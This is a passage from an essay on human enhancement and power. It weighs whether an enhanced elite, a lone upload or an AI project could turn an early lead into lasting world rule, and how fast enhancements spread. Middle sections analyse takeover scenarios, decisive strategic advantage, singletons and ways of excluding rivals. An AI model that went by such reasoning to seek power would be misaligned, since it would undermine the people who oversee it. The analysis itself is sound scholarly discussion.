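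The economist Robin Hanson replied to Vinge in 1998 that the easy ways of raising human intelligence would soon run out, and that each further improvement would be harder. This argument fits drugs well, because evolution has had a very long time to adjust the brain's chemistry, and there may be few improvements left that are as simple as taking more of something. It fits genetic enhancement less well, since chicken breeding suggests that large improvements may come from combining common variants that nobody has yet brought together in one individual. The main limit on genetic enhancement is the time it takes to grow a person, and Hanson's argument doesn't depend on that.

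AI has since overtaken almost every form of amplification on Vinge's list. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, which organizers later did. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online event against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Vinge also wanted interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer. Billions of people now carry a computer in their pocket, which has made them better informed but not superhuman.

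His argument wrongly assumed that engineers would have to understand what we are before they could build a machine to match us. Instead, they trained large networks and found out afterwards what the networks could do. This method also allows a kind of trial and error that human enhancement can't. An AI company can train a hundred small models, delete ninety-nine and copy the best one as often as it likes. Nobody can do this with children, and any decent society would stop anyone who tried.

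AI does amplify people in a weaker sense, by letting them do more than they could without it. Some Anthropic employees put their own productivity at about 12 times its unaided level. If their estimates are anywhere near right, they are the most amplified researchers on record. Their work also goes into the next model, so the loop is recursive, but each round improves the model and not the employees' brains. If they lost access to Claude, they would be back to their old productivity the same day.

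Uploading is therefore the only human route with a clear path to a fast runaway. Brain-computer interfaces might support a slow one if someone learned how to use them to add to an adult's thinking. Drugs improve thinking too little to cause a runaway, and enhancing embryos takes too long. AI could speed up research on all of these routes, perhaps enormously, and a group with the best AI might get iterated selection or uploading to work decades earlier than expected. AI would then be doing the inventing, and the enhanced people would be partly a product of its work.

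## How an early lead could become lasting rule

A group could enhance itself first without ruling anybody. Families who used repeated embryo selection, if it ever works, would have remarkably clever children, and everyone else could still outvote them and tax them. The claim that such a group would rule for good depends on five premises, which writers on the subject seldom set out together:

1. Some people get a powerful enhancement before everyone else.
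2. Their advantage grows with time.
3. They can turn the advantage into power over other people.
4. They can use that power to keep others from catching up.
5. Nothing that happens later undoes their position.

The premise that access would be unequal at first is easy to accept, because almost every technology has reached some people before others, even without a singularity. How long the rest wait depends largely on how fast prices fall. The other four premises are harder to satisfy, and a singularity would help with some of them much more than with others.

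### Bostrom's upload

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a case in which all five would come true very quickly. He supposes that uploading arrives before human-level AI. An uploaded person is easier to enhance than a living one, and past some point the upload could begin to improve itself, as in Good's loop. If this happens suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at roughly the human level. It could then invent new technologies very fast, and might be able to stop other people from uploading if it wanted to.

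In this kind of outcome, the future would reflect the preferences of one egoistical person. Bostrom called it a "shriek", his term for outcomes in which some form of posthuman life comes about but achieves only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. He thought shrieks as a group had a substantial probability.

This scenario depends mainly on the upload becoming superhuman "suddenly". If that took ten years, other people would upload themselves in the meantime, and some of them would have more computers. Bostrom also doesn't explain how the upload would stop them. At the start it is a program on a machine that somebody else may own and can switch off.

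His opening assumption also looks less plausible now. AI in 2026 is far ahead of brain emulation, so the first upload would probably wake up in a world that already had very capable AI systems, whose owners could use them to watch it. The scenario is still useful as the purest example of an enhanced person ruling alone, and it shows how much the outcome depends on speed.

### What a head start is worth

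A hypothetical model makes the role of speed clearer. A leader has ability A(t) at time t. A follower repeats everything the leader did, L years later, so the follower's ability is A(t − L). The leader's advantage is the ratio A(t) / A(t − L).

If two groups' abilities grow exponentially at the same rate g, and one trails the other by a fixed time L, the leader is always e^(gL) times as able as the follower. For example, if ability doubles every year and the lag is two years, the leader stays four times as able.

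If growth is hyperbolic, ability is proportional to 1/s, where s is the time left until the curve would reach infinity. The follower always has L years more to go, so the ratio is (s + L)/s, which rises without limit as s approaches zero. If growth follows an S-curve, the leader slows down first and the follower draws level. With a two-year lag, the three cases look like this:

| Growth | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's |
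|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 4 at all times |
| Hyperbolic | 1.2 with ten years left, 3 with one year left, 21 with a tenth of a year left |
| S-curve, doubling every year at first | 4 early on, 2.5 when the leader is halfway up, 1.2 four years after that, and 1 in the end |

The ratio of the leader's ability to a follower's therefore keeps growing only if ability grows faster than exponentially, at least for a while. A singularity matters most to arguments that assume a growing ratio. But a constant ratio is enough for the leader if it is large. If ability doubled every month, without ever becoming infinite, a follower two years behind would be 24 doublings behind, a ratio of almost 17 million, while a follower three months behind would face a ratio of 8.

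For the slow routes to enhancement, the model predicts that an early lead would not widen. Embryo selection adds a roughly fixed number of IQ points in each generation. Using Nucleus's figure of 7 points, a group that started one generation late would stay 7 points behind, which is less than half a standard deviation. That gap could still matter in competition for the very top jobs.

The follower does not fall further behind in time in any of these cases. Whatever the leader can do today, the follower can do in two years, unless something interferes. Growth alone can give the leader a period of great superiority, which could be overwhelming if growth is hyperbolic, but it can't make the lead permanent. To make it permanent, the leader has to use that period to stop the follower.

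The model leaves out a lot, including changes in the lag, which is unlikely to stay fixed. Followers can shorten it by copying what worked and skipping what didn't, while a leader can lengthen it by hiding its methods or buying up scarce equipment. If the lag shrank so that it was always a fifth of the time remaining, s, the hyperbolic ratio would stay at 1.2.

The size of a lead also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the leader's score is a million and the follower's is 250,000, but what people can achieve depends on the number of doublings behind each score. The leader then has about 20 doublings and the follower about 18, so a fourfold lead in score is only an 11 percent lead in doublings.

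In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reached a similar conclusion from military history. He argues that in several periods over the last 300 years, the most powerful state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made history run ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. If history ran a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Even without a sudden jump, he put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 percent or more. However, he described this as an argument by analogy and was not very confident in it.

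Yudkowsky described a more extreme case in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his scenario, one country gets uploaded researchers one day before its rivals. He suggested that if the country already had machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, the uploads might be running at 100,000 times human speed within an hour. At that speed, each upload would do about 270 years of thinking in a day.

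Both arguments depend on how quickly designs can be turned into hardware. The navies of 1860 could draw on the shipyards and coal of 1860. A group with plans for the weapons of thirty years from now would still have to build them with today's factories, so its lead in weapons would grow only as fast as it could build them. Yudkowsky's example avoids this delay by assuming that the atomic factories already exist. Without them, the uploads would have to wait for ordinary chip factories to supply faster hardware, and a one-day lead might not grow much.

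### From ability to power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to achieve complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which discusses the book's chapter on this idea, lists what would make such a lead more likely. A faster takeoff widens the gap between projects, the gap lasts longer when ideas spread slowly, and AI might solve the problem of keeping a project's members loyal. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years.

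Grace adds that the copies of an AI system could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. If thousands of different owners controlled the copies, they wouldn't act as a unit. The same would be true of an enhanced class of ten million people. Its members would run rival companies, support rival parties and serve in rival armies, and many would find their unenhanced allies more useful than their enhanced competitors.

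A small group might act as a unit more easily, but it starts further from dominance. In Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team needn't outproduce everyone, since it could steal, or aim only to control the strongest armies. Christiano answered that a firm that rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with confiscating other people's. In the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, Carl Shulman similarly doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood what uploads could do would leave a private company in charge of them.

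Readers of Grace's post raised the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better weapons brought down states with millions of subjects. Others replied that large numbers of those empires' local enemies had joined the Spanish, and that European diseases did much of the damage. This makes the conquests weaker evidence for what technology can do alone, but they are still worrying because an enhanced group could look for allies too. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the same discussion that the allies might not realize until afterwards who had won.

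The other example is the atomic bomb. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own, let alone to rule the world. One of Grace's readers thought it could have done so if it had been ruthless enough. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. American leaders were also reluctant to take a gamble that might have destroyed their own country. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. If so, an elite of enhanced humans might hesitate where a machine wouldn't, although Vinge would not have counted on that, because he expected amplified people to keep their aggressive instincts.

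Enhancement can bring power without a singularity. Silver's GenRich gain power over centuries by owning companies and newspapers, and many of their ancestors were already rich. A small group that starts out weak would need a singularity, or something close to it, because only an enormous gap in ability could make up for having so few people, factories and soldiers.

### Hanson on why leads leak away

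Hanson thinks people who expect a lone project to race ahead misunderstand how innovation works. In the 2008 debate he imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself and emerge only when it was ready to dominate most industries. He then asked why anyone should believe its business plan.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and showed the public hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anybody that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he organized his team around that idea. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a few great insights are rarely enough, because tools become effective through thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a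 large community of people who build and use them.

Hanson expanded the argument in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He sees intelligence as being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. To take over the world, a small project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, with a tiny share of the world's resources. Keeping its discoveries secret would stop others from building on them, but the project would lose the income from selling them. He compares people who expect a lone superintelligence to somebody in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who might then picture a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to demand the town's obedience.

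In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson counts perhaps four earlier times when a faster kind of growth began: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The winners took far more of the gains in some transitions than in others. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information became easier to copy and harder to keep secret. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that research on innovation finds mostly small steps and only an occasional big one.

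Parts of Hanson's argument now look weaker. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". The AI systems of 2026 also count against the idea that there is no one place to improve intelligence, since the same basic training method made them better at law, programming and mathematics together. His point about leaks has held up better, because several companies built systems of similar ability within a few years of each other.

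Kokotajlo argues that a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world if it can read everyone else's discoveries and hide its own. In an invented example, a leader makes 12 innovations a year and each of four rivals makes 10. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader has 52 new innovations to use each year and each rival has 40, although the leader made fewer than a quarter of the total. If everyone publishes half, the figures are 32 and 31, so secrecy gives the leader very little advantage.

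With the same numbers, if the four rivals shared their work only with each other, each would still have 40 and the leader would be down to 12. Kokotajlo doubts that such a coalition would hold together, because AI research depends more than trade does on a small number of exceptional people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but one family or company would find it much harder to turn a coalition of many countries into private rule.

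Kokotajlo also has to explain why Britain failed to do this during the Industrial Revolution. It passed laws to keep its machines and skilled workers at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the knowledge out. He thinks an AI company leaks less than an entire economy, and that leaks won't speed up as much as research does. In his favour, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

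Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the outcome depends on how steeply technology advances. If it advances smoothly enough, nobody can take everything, even if nobody shares. If it advances more steeply, a leader who keeps discoveries private will pull away as its gains compound, but not if the participants trade discoveries. If there are cliffs, where one further discovery brings a sudden large advance, that discovery could give one participant the option of taking over, however much they had all shared until then. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs. Hanson had seen no good argument for that, and warned that treating a technology as a war for total victory can start such a war, because each side then has reason to stop sharing.

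Most human enhancement looks smooth on this scale, because better drugs and genetic scores arrive in small steps and scientists publish most of them. Uploading, the route in Bostrom's lone-upload scenario, is the exception. Even Hanson, Bostrom's chief critic, accepts that a sudden lead is plausible there. An emulation that almost works is nearly useless, so the last missing piece could make a sudden difference. Hanson wrote that one group could gain enormous wealth if it found that piece when computers were already cheap enough to run uploads for far less than a human wage.

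Shared growth also needn't include everyone. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* accepts, for the sake of argument, that many organizations would develop AI and uploads together and grow rich peacefully. Ordinary people could still do badly if keeping them alive became a less and less profitable use of land and energy. Hanson answers that they could live on what they own if property rights hold. The post replies with the example of nomads, whom farming societies pushed aside by force. Hanson's own history of farming fits this quite well, since farmers shared their methods with other farmers. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho draws a similar comparison with colonialism's effects on indigenous societies, and expects AI to produce far more inequality than ever before unless governments adapt. Hanson's argument therefore works well against the idea of one person or company ruling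 the world, but much less well against the idea of a large enhanced class whose members share freely among themselves.

### Keeping others out

If leads tend to leak, a group that wants to keep one has to block the leaks. The most complete form of success would be a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A dictator or an upload could head a singleton, but a democratic world republic would also count as one. Bostrom sees advantages in a good singleton, such as an end to arms races, and suggests that a fair one, set up in advance, could prevent an elite from using a new technology to seize everything.

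He expected intelligent life from Earth to form a singleton of some kind eventually, and thought one could arise if a single group got far enough ahead in AI or nanotechnology. The group could use its lead to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies that mattered to its security. Reliable lie detection, better surveillance and mind control would make this easier, while strong cryptography would make some kinds of central control harder.

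How hard it is to exclude people depends on the enhancement. Any competent chemist who has a pill can probably work out how to make it. Embryo selection needs a laboratory and a list of genetic variants, which is easy to copy. Silver's point that a clinic could open in any country that allowed it also means that an elite would struggle to stop everybody else from using the technique. Uploads would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few very expensive factories, so a group that controlled the factories could exclude others for much longer.

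Law can also exclude people without any technology, as it did to protect hereditary nobles, so exclusion doesn't strictly require a singularity. But speed would help a great deal, because it would leave opponents less time to organize. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster while people think and talk at their usual speed, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They compare this with a world in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times faster, a law that took a parliament two years to pass would be out of date by what used to be twenty years of progress.

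They treat takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI itself. Ord's reasons to consider restricting recursive self-improvement also include a wider gap between the leader and its nearest rival, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

### What ended earlier elites

An elite that had shut everyone else out would still have to stay in power, as the nobles of Venice did for five hundred years. In 1297 they largely closed membership of the Great Council to families outside their circle, and their descendants governed the city until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797.

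A singleton could not fall to an outsider, as the Venetian nobles did, because there would be none. Bostrom listed several things that normally limit the damage a bad government can do: better-run states overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, its people learn of technologies from abroad, and the example of happier countries encourages them to reform or rebel. None of these would restrain a bad government that controlled the whole world. He therefore thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if it also had the technology to prevent challenges from within.

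Many regimes have ended because of challenges from within, and the simplest cause of such challenges is the ruler's death. Oliver Cromwell's republic in England outlasted him by less than two years, and Spain held free elections about a year and a half after Francisco Franco died in 1975. Some regimes survive more than one succession, as the Kim family's has in North Korea, but each succession is a risk. Drugs or gene therapies that stopped ageing would remove most of that risk, as would uploading the ruler's mind to a computer.

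Longer lives would not protect rulers from their colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings only about a tenth. A ruler who never ages might face even more plots, because an ambitious deputy who can't expect to inherit has less reason to wait. Enhancement would make the deputies cleverer too. A single upload could try to avoid this by filling every important post with copies of itself, but the copies' experiences would differ from the first day, and each would want power as much as the original did.

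Elites have also depended on the people below them. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied and joined the crowds they had been ordered to shoot at, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Iran in 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the government's income a few months before the shah fled. Enhancing an elite's intelligence would not by itself change this, because somebody would still have to grow its food, repair its power stations and guard its doors.

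Automation could end rulers' reliance on people to work and follow orders. Between 1900 and 1960, engines replaced most of America's working horses, and the number of horses fell from 21 million to 3 million. Horses could not strike, vote or mutiny, so their disappearance had almost no political effect. People would have years in which to object, but their strongest means of objecting has often been to stop work or refuse an order. Neither would matter much if machines did the work and the guarding. Machines might also protect a ruler against coups, if they obeyed the ruler and not the general or engineer who looked after them.

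Even a large improvement in safety is a long way from permanence. Suppose that an elite faces the same risk of losing power every year:

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

An elite that faces a constant yearly risk of losing power, however small, will eventually lose it, though even a century of its rule would be bad enough for the people living under it. To have a chance of ruling forever, the elite would have to keep reducing that risk quickly enough. If the risk were a half in the first year, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the elite would still be certain to lose power eventually. If the yearly risks were instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, it would have an even chance of ruling forever. A singularity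 could help by supplying better surveillance and more obedient machines, but only if each improvement favoured the rulers over their opponents.

An enhanced elite would also have to compete with machines, which no earlier aristocracy did. Bayesian Investor (2014), in a review of Bostrom's book, argues that a superintelligence derived from a human would probably improve itself more slowly than one engineered from scratch. Its early lead would then be smaller, and an engineered superintelligence would be more likely to overtake it. To keep their lead, enhanced people would have to prevent everyone else from building better machines, or own the machines themselves.

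## Whether enhancement would spread to everyone

An elite can't stay ahead with an enhancement that everyone else can soon buy. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, a short exchange of letters, Ting and Kurzweil (2014) debated whether everyone would soon be able to buy enhancements. Joseph Ting, who taught public health in Queensland, thought that enhancement might end rivalry and even war if everybody had it, but that enhanced people would more likely outdo, outlive and perhaps exploit those who couldn't afford it.

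Kurzweil replied that all information technology has a deflation rate of about 50 percent. He wrote that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, but now there were about six billion of them, and they were much better and very cheap. He argued that the rich buy a technology while it doesn't work very well, and that "by the time a technology is perfected it is almost free".

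His letter gives no period for the 50 percent, but in a later talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he explained that the same amount of computing costs half what it did a year ago. Over fifteen years, that makes computing about 33,000 times cheaper. Phone prices haven't fallen that much, because manufacturers use much of the gain to make phones better. For example, two years of progress at Kurzweil's rate could produce a phone twice as good at half the price.

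Ting accepted the point about phones but said that their quality still differs after everyone owns one. He compared the latest iPhone with a Nokia that couldn't connect to the internet, and added that networks in poor countries might be slow whatever phone people had. He expected the same with enhancement, because competition and prestige would keep the price of the best version high.

Kurzweil and Ting can both be right, because Kurzweil's claim is about the price of a fixed level of quality and Ting's is about the gap between the best version and the one an ordinary buyer can afford. Ordinary buyers who get each version two years late would see steady improvement but never catch up, like the follower in the previous section's model.

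Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a long FAQ from the main transhumanist organization, makes Kurzweil's argument. Bostrom (1998) had drafted the core of the argument, that experimental medical procedures go first to research subjects and the very rich, then become routine and cheaper. The current version adds that an average citizen of a rich country, with antibiotics and recorded music, lives better than any king did five hundred years ago. But it concedes to Ting that intelligence amplification might at first be so expensive that only the wealthiest could buy it, and that they would then become smarter and even richer.

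That concession describes a feedback loop, and the comparison with kings doesn't address it, because antibiotics made everyone's life better without taking any power away from kings.

### How earlier technologies spread

The economists Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. They estimated two things for each technology and country. The adoption lag is the time between the invention of a technology and its arrival in the country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses it compared with Western countries, after allowing for differences in income. Here are some of their averages:

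| Technology | Invented | Average years to arrive | Use in the average country, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 78% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Kurzweil is right that new technologies reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries only a few years after rich ones. Ting is right that arrival isn't all that matters, because the average country used the 25 technologies studied less than half as intensively as Western countries did.

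Comin and Mestieri also find that the gap in use is wider for newer technologies, though the trend isn't steady, since the table shows larger gaps for cars and telephones than for mobile phones. They found that a continuous decline fits their data better than a single break around 1860. The figure for kidney transplants probably makes the spread of medicine look better than it was, because they had usable estimates for only 24 countries, compared with 71 for mobile phones.

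Their data end around the turn of the century, before cheap phones reached most of Africa, so the table understates Kurzweil's best example. More recent figures still show a large gap. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 94 percent of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. Mobile users in the high-income countries also used nearly eight times as much data each.

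Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of that widening. A technology can therefore reach every country while the income gap between rich and poor countries grows. This evidence is about countries, though, whereas an enhanced elite would presumably live in many of them.

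### IVF and the price of choosing an embryo

IVF is a better test than the phone, because embryo selection depends on it. More than ten million IVF babies have been born since the first in 1978. In the United States, one cycle typically costs between $15,000 and $20,000. In the 2000s, a cycle usually cost about $12,400, or around $20,000 in today's money, so the real price has hardly changed. At Kurzweil's rate, a $20,000 procedure would cost 61 cents after fifteen years.

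In 2025 the World Health Organization warned that in some places a single cycle of IVF costs twice the average household's yearly income. Access in rich countries depends heavily on who pays. Israel funds IVF for women up to the age of 45 until they have two children, and about 5 percent of babies there are born through it, compared with 2.6 percent in the United States in 2023. In Britain the National Health Service paid for 35 percent of IVF cycles in 2019 but 27 percent in 2023.

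Reading an embryo's DNA, by contrast, has followed Kurzweil's rule. He says the first human genome cost a billion dollars. In April 2026, GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced a test that sequences an embryo's whole genome for less than $500. The test screens for mutations in more than 3,200 genes associated with disease, but the companies were still developing polygenic scores to go with it.

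Companies that sell predictions about embryos charge much more. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one, Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. In 2025 it charged $50,000 for any number of embryos. Its competitor Orchid charged about $2,500 per embryo, and Nucleus charged about $6,000 for up to twenty. In late 2026 a radio programme, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*, gave that price for Herasight's service in its headline, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that one patient had paid Nucleus about $10,000.

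One price seems to have halved in a year and another to have risen by two-thirds, but neither change means much because the companies bundle different services. It matters more that sequencing ten embryos now costs less than $5,000, while producing them through IVF costs three or four times as much and isn't getting cheaper. Even if the scores became free, parents would still have to pay for IVF.

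Many of the early customers were technology workers and investors in Silicon Valley, according to press reports in 2025. This fits Kurzweil's account of who buys a technology before it works well.

### Where the comparison with phones fails

Surgery is harder to scale up than phone production, because a surgeon can operate on only so many people in a week, while a phone factory can make another million phones with few extra workers. Laser eye surgery is a favourable case for falling prices, because most patients pay for it themselves and clinics compete for them. It cost roughly $2,000 per eye in the late 1990s and costs only a little more today. After inflation, its price has fallen by something like 40 percent in 25 years, which is less than it would fall in one year at Kurzweil's rate.

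Cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear, are the closest existing technology to a brain implant that enhances people. Their electronics have improved enormously since they went on sale in the United States in the 1980s, but an implant still costs tens of thousands of dollars, including the operation and the training afterwards. Robots might eventually do the surgery cheaply, but the price would then fall because of the robots, not because implants contain chips.

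Timing matters even more for genetic enhancement. Someone who couldn't afford a phone in 1999 could buy a better one in 2014, but someone whose parents couldn't afford embryo selection in 2026 can only ever buy it for their own children. Falling prices therefore help the next generation catch up without helping adults who are already competing with enhanced people their own age.

Patents can also keep the price of a treatment high long after it has become cheap to make. Drug combinations that kept people with HIV alive reached rich countries in 1996. In 2000 they typically cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 in 2001, which shows that making the pills accounted for little of the old price. South Africa, where millions of people had the virus, began its public treatment programme only in 2004. That eight-year lag is short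 compared with those in Comin and Mestieri's table, but an enormous number of people died during it.

Gene editing is an extreme case of this problem. The molecular tools are inexpensive, but the first approved CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, had a US list price of $2.2 million in 2023.

Kurzweil's argument therefore works better for some enhancements than for others. It is strong for software and for anything that amounts to a list of genetic variants, reasonable for a pill once the patent expires, and weak for surgery and IVF. Uploading would be a mixed case, because the scan would be expensive but the computers running the mind would keep getting cheaper.

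### Positional goods

If all these obstacles disappeared and everybody received the same enhancement on the same day, whether people were satisfied would depend on why they wanted it. A *positional good* is something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea in 1976 and compared it to a crowd at a parade, where nobody sees any better if everyone stands on tiptoe.

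Humanity+ applies the distinction to genetic enhancement. Health, clear thinking and emotional well-being are worth having whatever other people have, while the benefits of height, good looks and assertiveness come mostly at the expense of rivals. Most enhancements bring both kinds of benefit. For example, if a medical school admits the ten highest scorers out of 100 applicants and every applicant gains 7 IQ points, the same ten get in, but their patients may get better doctors.

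During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that pace, a country gained 7 points in a little over twenty years without any embryo selection. Psychologists disagree about how much of the rise was a real gain in intelligence. Test publishers kept resetting the average to 100, so an average person still scored 100.

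Kurzweil's answers about inequality tend to address people's absolute access to technology and leave out their position relative to others. Gonzalez and Kurzweil (2011) discussed Ting's worry in *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*, three years before Ting raised it. Kurzweil told David Gonzalez, a high-school student, that an African child with a smartphone had access to more information than the American president had fifteen years earlier. That may well be true, and wonderful for the child, but the child still has to compete with people who own today's technology.

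Ranks stay the same only if everyone gains equally. They would change if an enhancement worked better for people who started lower, as spectacles do. They would also change if it worked better for those who already had good schools and useful connections, in which case universal access could widen the gap.

People's absolute level of ability also matters politically, even when their ranks stay the same. A person who can read a contract is harder to cheat, even if the other side's lawyer reads faster. So universal enhancement might protect ordinary people from some kinds of domination while leaving the same families at the top.

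When a good is barely positional, meaning that its value depends little on others lacking it, it is hard to justify making some people wait until everybody can have it. *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2004) endorses the columnist Annalee Newitz's remark, made about a hypothetical longevity pill, that life is good "but only if everybody has equal access to it". Yet refusing the pill would not make anyone else live longer. The better reason to worry is that people who lived for centuries could accumulate wealth and offices, which are positional.

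### Sparrow's obsolete generations

Kurzweil treats constant improvement as the solution to unequal access. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that such improvement could make life worse even for people who are enhanced. He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that a five-year-old version seems clunky and a ten-year-old one embarrassing. He sets aside the possibility of a singularity, which he doubts will happen.

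Many enhancements would be harder to replace than a phone. Parents can select or edit an embryo only once. An implant may have to go in while the brain is still developing, as Vinge also thought. In an adult, the operation may damage the tissue that the next model needs. Sparrow imagines somebody who has a USB port installed in the neck and later can't switch to a newer standard because the surgery harmed the nerves.

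Enhanced people would then be ahead only briefly. Sparrow estimates that most people now spend 20 or 30 years near the peak of their abilities relative to others. In his "enhanced rat race", that period might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would fall further behind each new group of young adults. Each person would still have good reason to enhance, since refusing would leave them behind their contemporaries as well, but everybody could end up worse off.

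*Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. Employers would want each group for a few years and then prefer the next. Unenhanced people would be obsolete too, although they had never agreed to take part.

The philosopher Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that supporters of enhancement need to address the problem of rapid obsolescence, but points out that it doesn't settle whether enhancement is a bad idea overall. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that the argument depends on speculation about rapid progress. Sparrow accepts that the argument requires rapid progress. He thinks that people who kept their advantage for three or four decades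 might find the decline no worse than ordinary ageing.

Rapid progress is doubtful for embryos in particular, because nobody can tell how well an edit has worked until the child grows up. In 2035, a company could advertise a new version of an edit as making its 2030 version obsolete, but the oldest children with the 2030 version would still be in kindergarten, and nobody would know for years whether the claim was true.

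Obsolescence weakens any particular group of enhanced people, because their abilities stay fixed while newcomers get better ones. But a family can buy the latest enhancements for each new generation. Sparrow himself observes that a given feature gets cheaper while the newest technology costs about the same as ever, so the same families may be able to afford the newest version each time.

Suppose the available enhancement improves by one IQ point a year, and rich families buy the current version while everybody else gets the version from ten years before. A child born to an ordinary family in 2055 gets the 2045 version, and is 5 points ahead of a rich person born in 2040 but 10 points behind rich children of the same age. Rich families therefore keep their lead in each generation, even though their older members fall behind younger people from ordinary families. Those older members could also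 still own the company that employs the younger people.

Obsolescence therefore makes it hard for one enhanced person or generation to rule for long on talent alone, but it is much less of an obstacle for a dynasty. It would not affect people who could update themselves, such as uploads. It would also give the first enhanced generation a strong motive to stop further progress once their own children had been enhanced.

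### What the public expects

Americans mostly expect enhancement to increase inequality. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent thought that brain chips for healthy people would do so because only the wealthy would be able to get them at first. Kurzweil could agree that only the wealthy would have them at first. A 2018 Pew question on gene editing for babies did not include that time limit, and 58 percent thought it very likely that inequality would increase because editing would be available only to the wealthy.

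Few people say they want the more radical enhancements. In a November 2021 Pew survey, only 20 percent said they would want a computer chip in their brain that let them process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six percent said widespread use of such chips would be bad for society, and 13 percent said it would be good. People were more open to gene editing to prevent disease. Nearly half said they would want it if it greatly reduced their own baby's risk of serious disease, though only 30 percent thought its widespread use would be good for society, and another 30 percent thought it would be bad.

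Gene editing for intelligence is more controversial than gene editing for health. In 2018, 80 percent of Americans said that changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent would take medical technology too far. A Pew survey of 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020 found that a median of 14 percent considered such a change appropriate, but in India 64 percent did.

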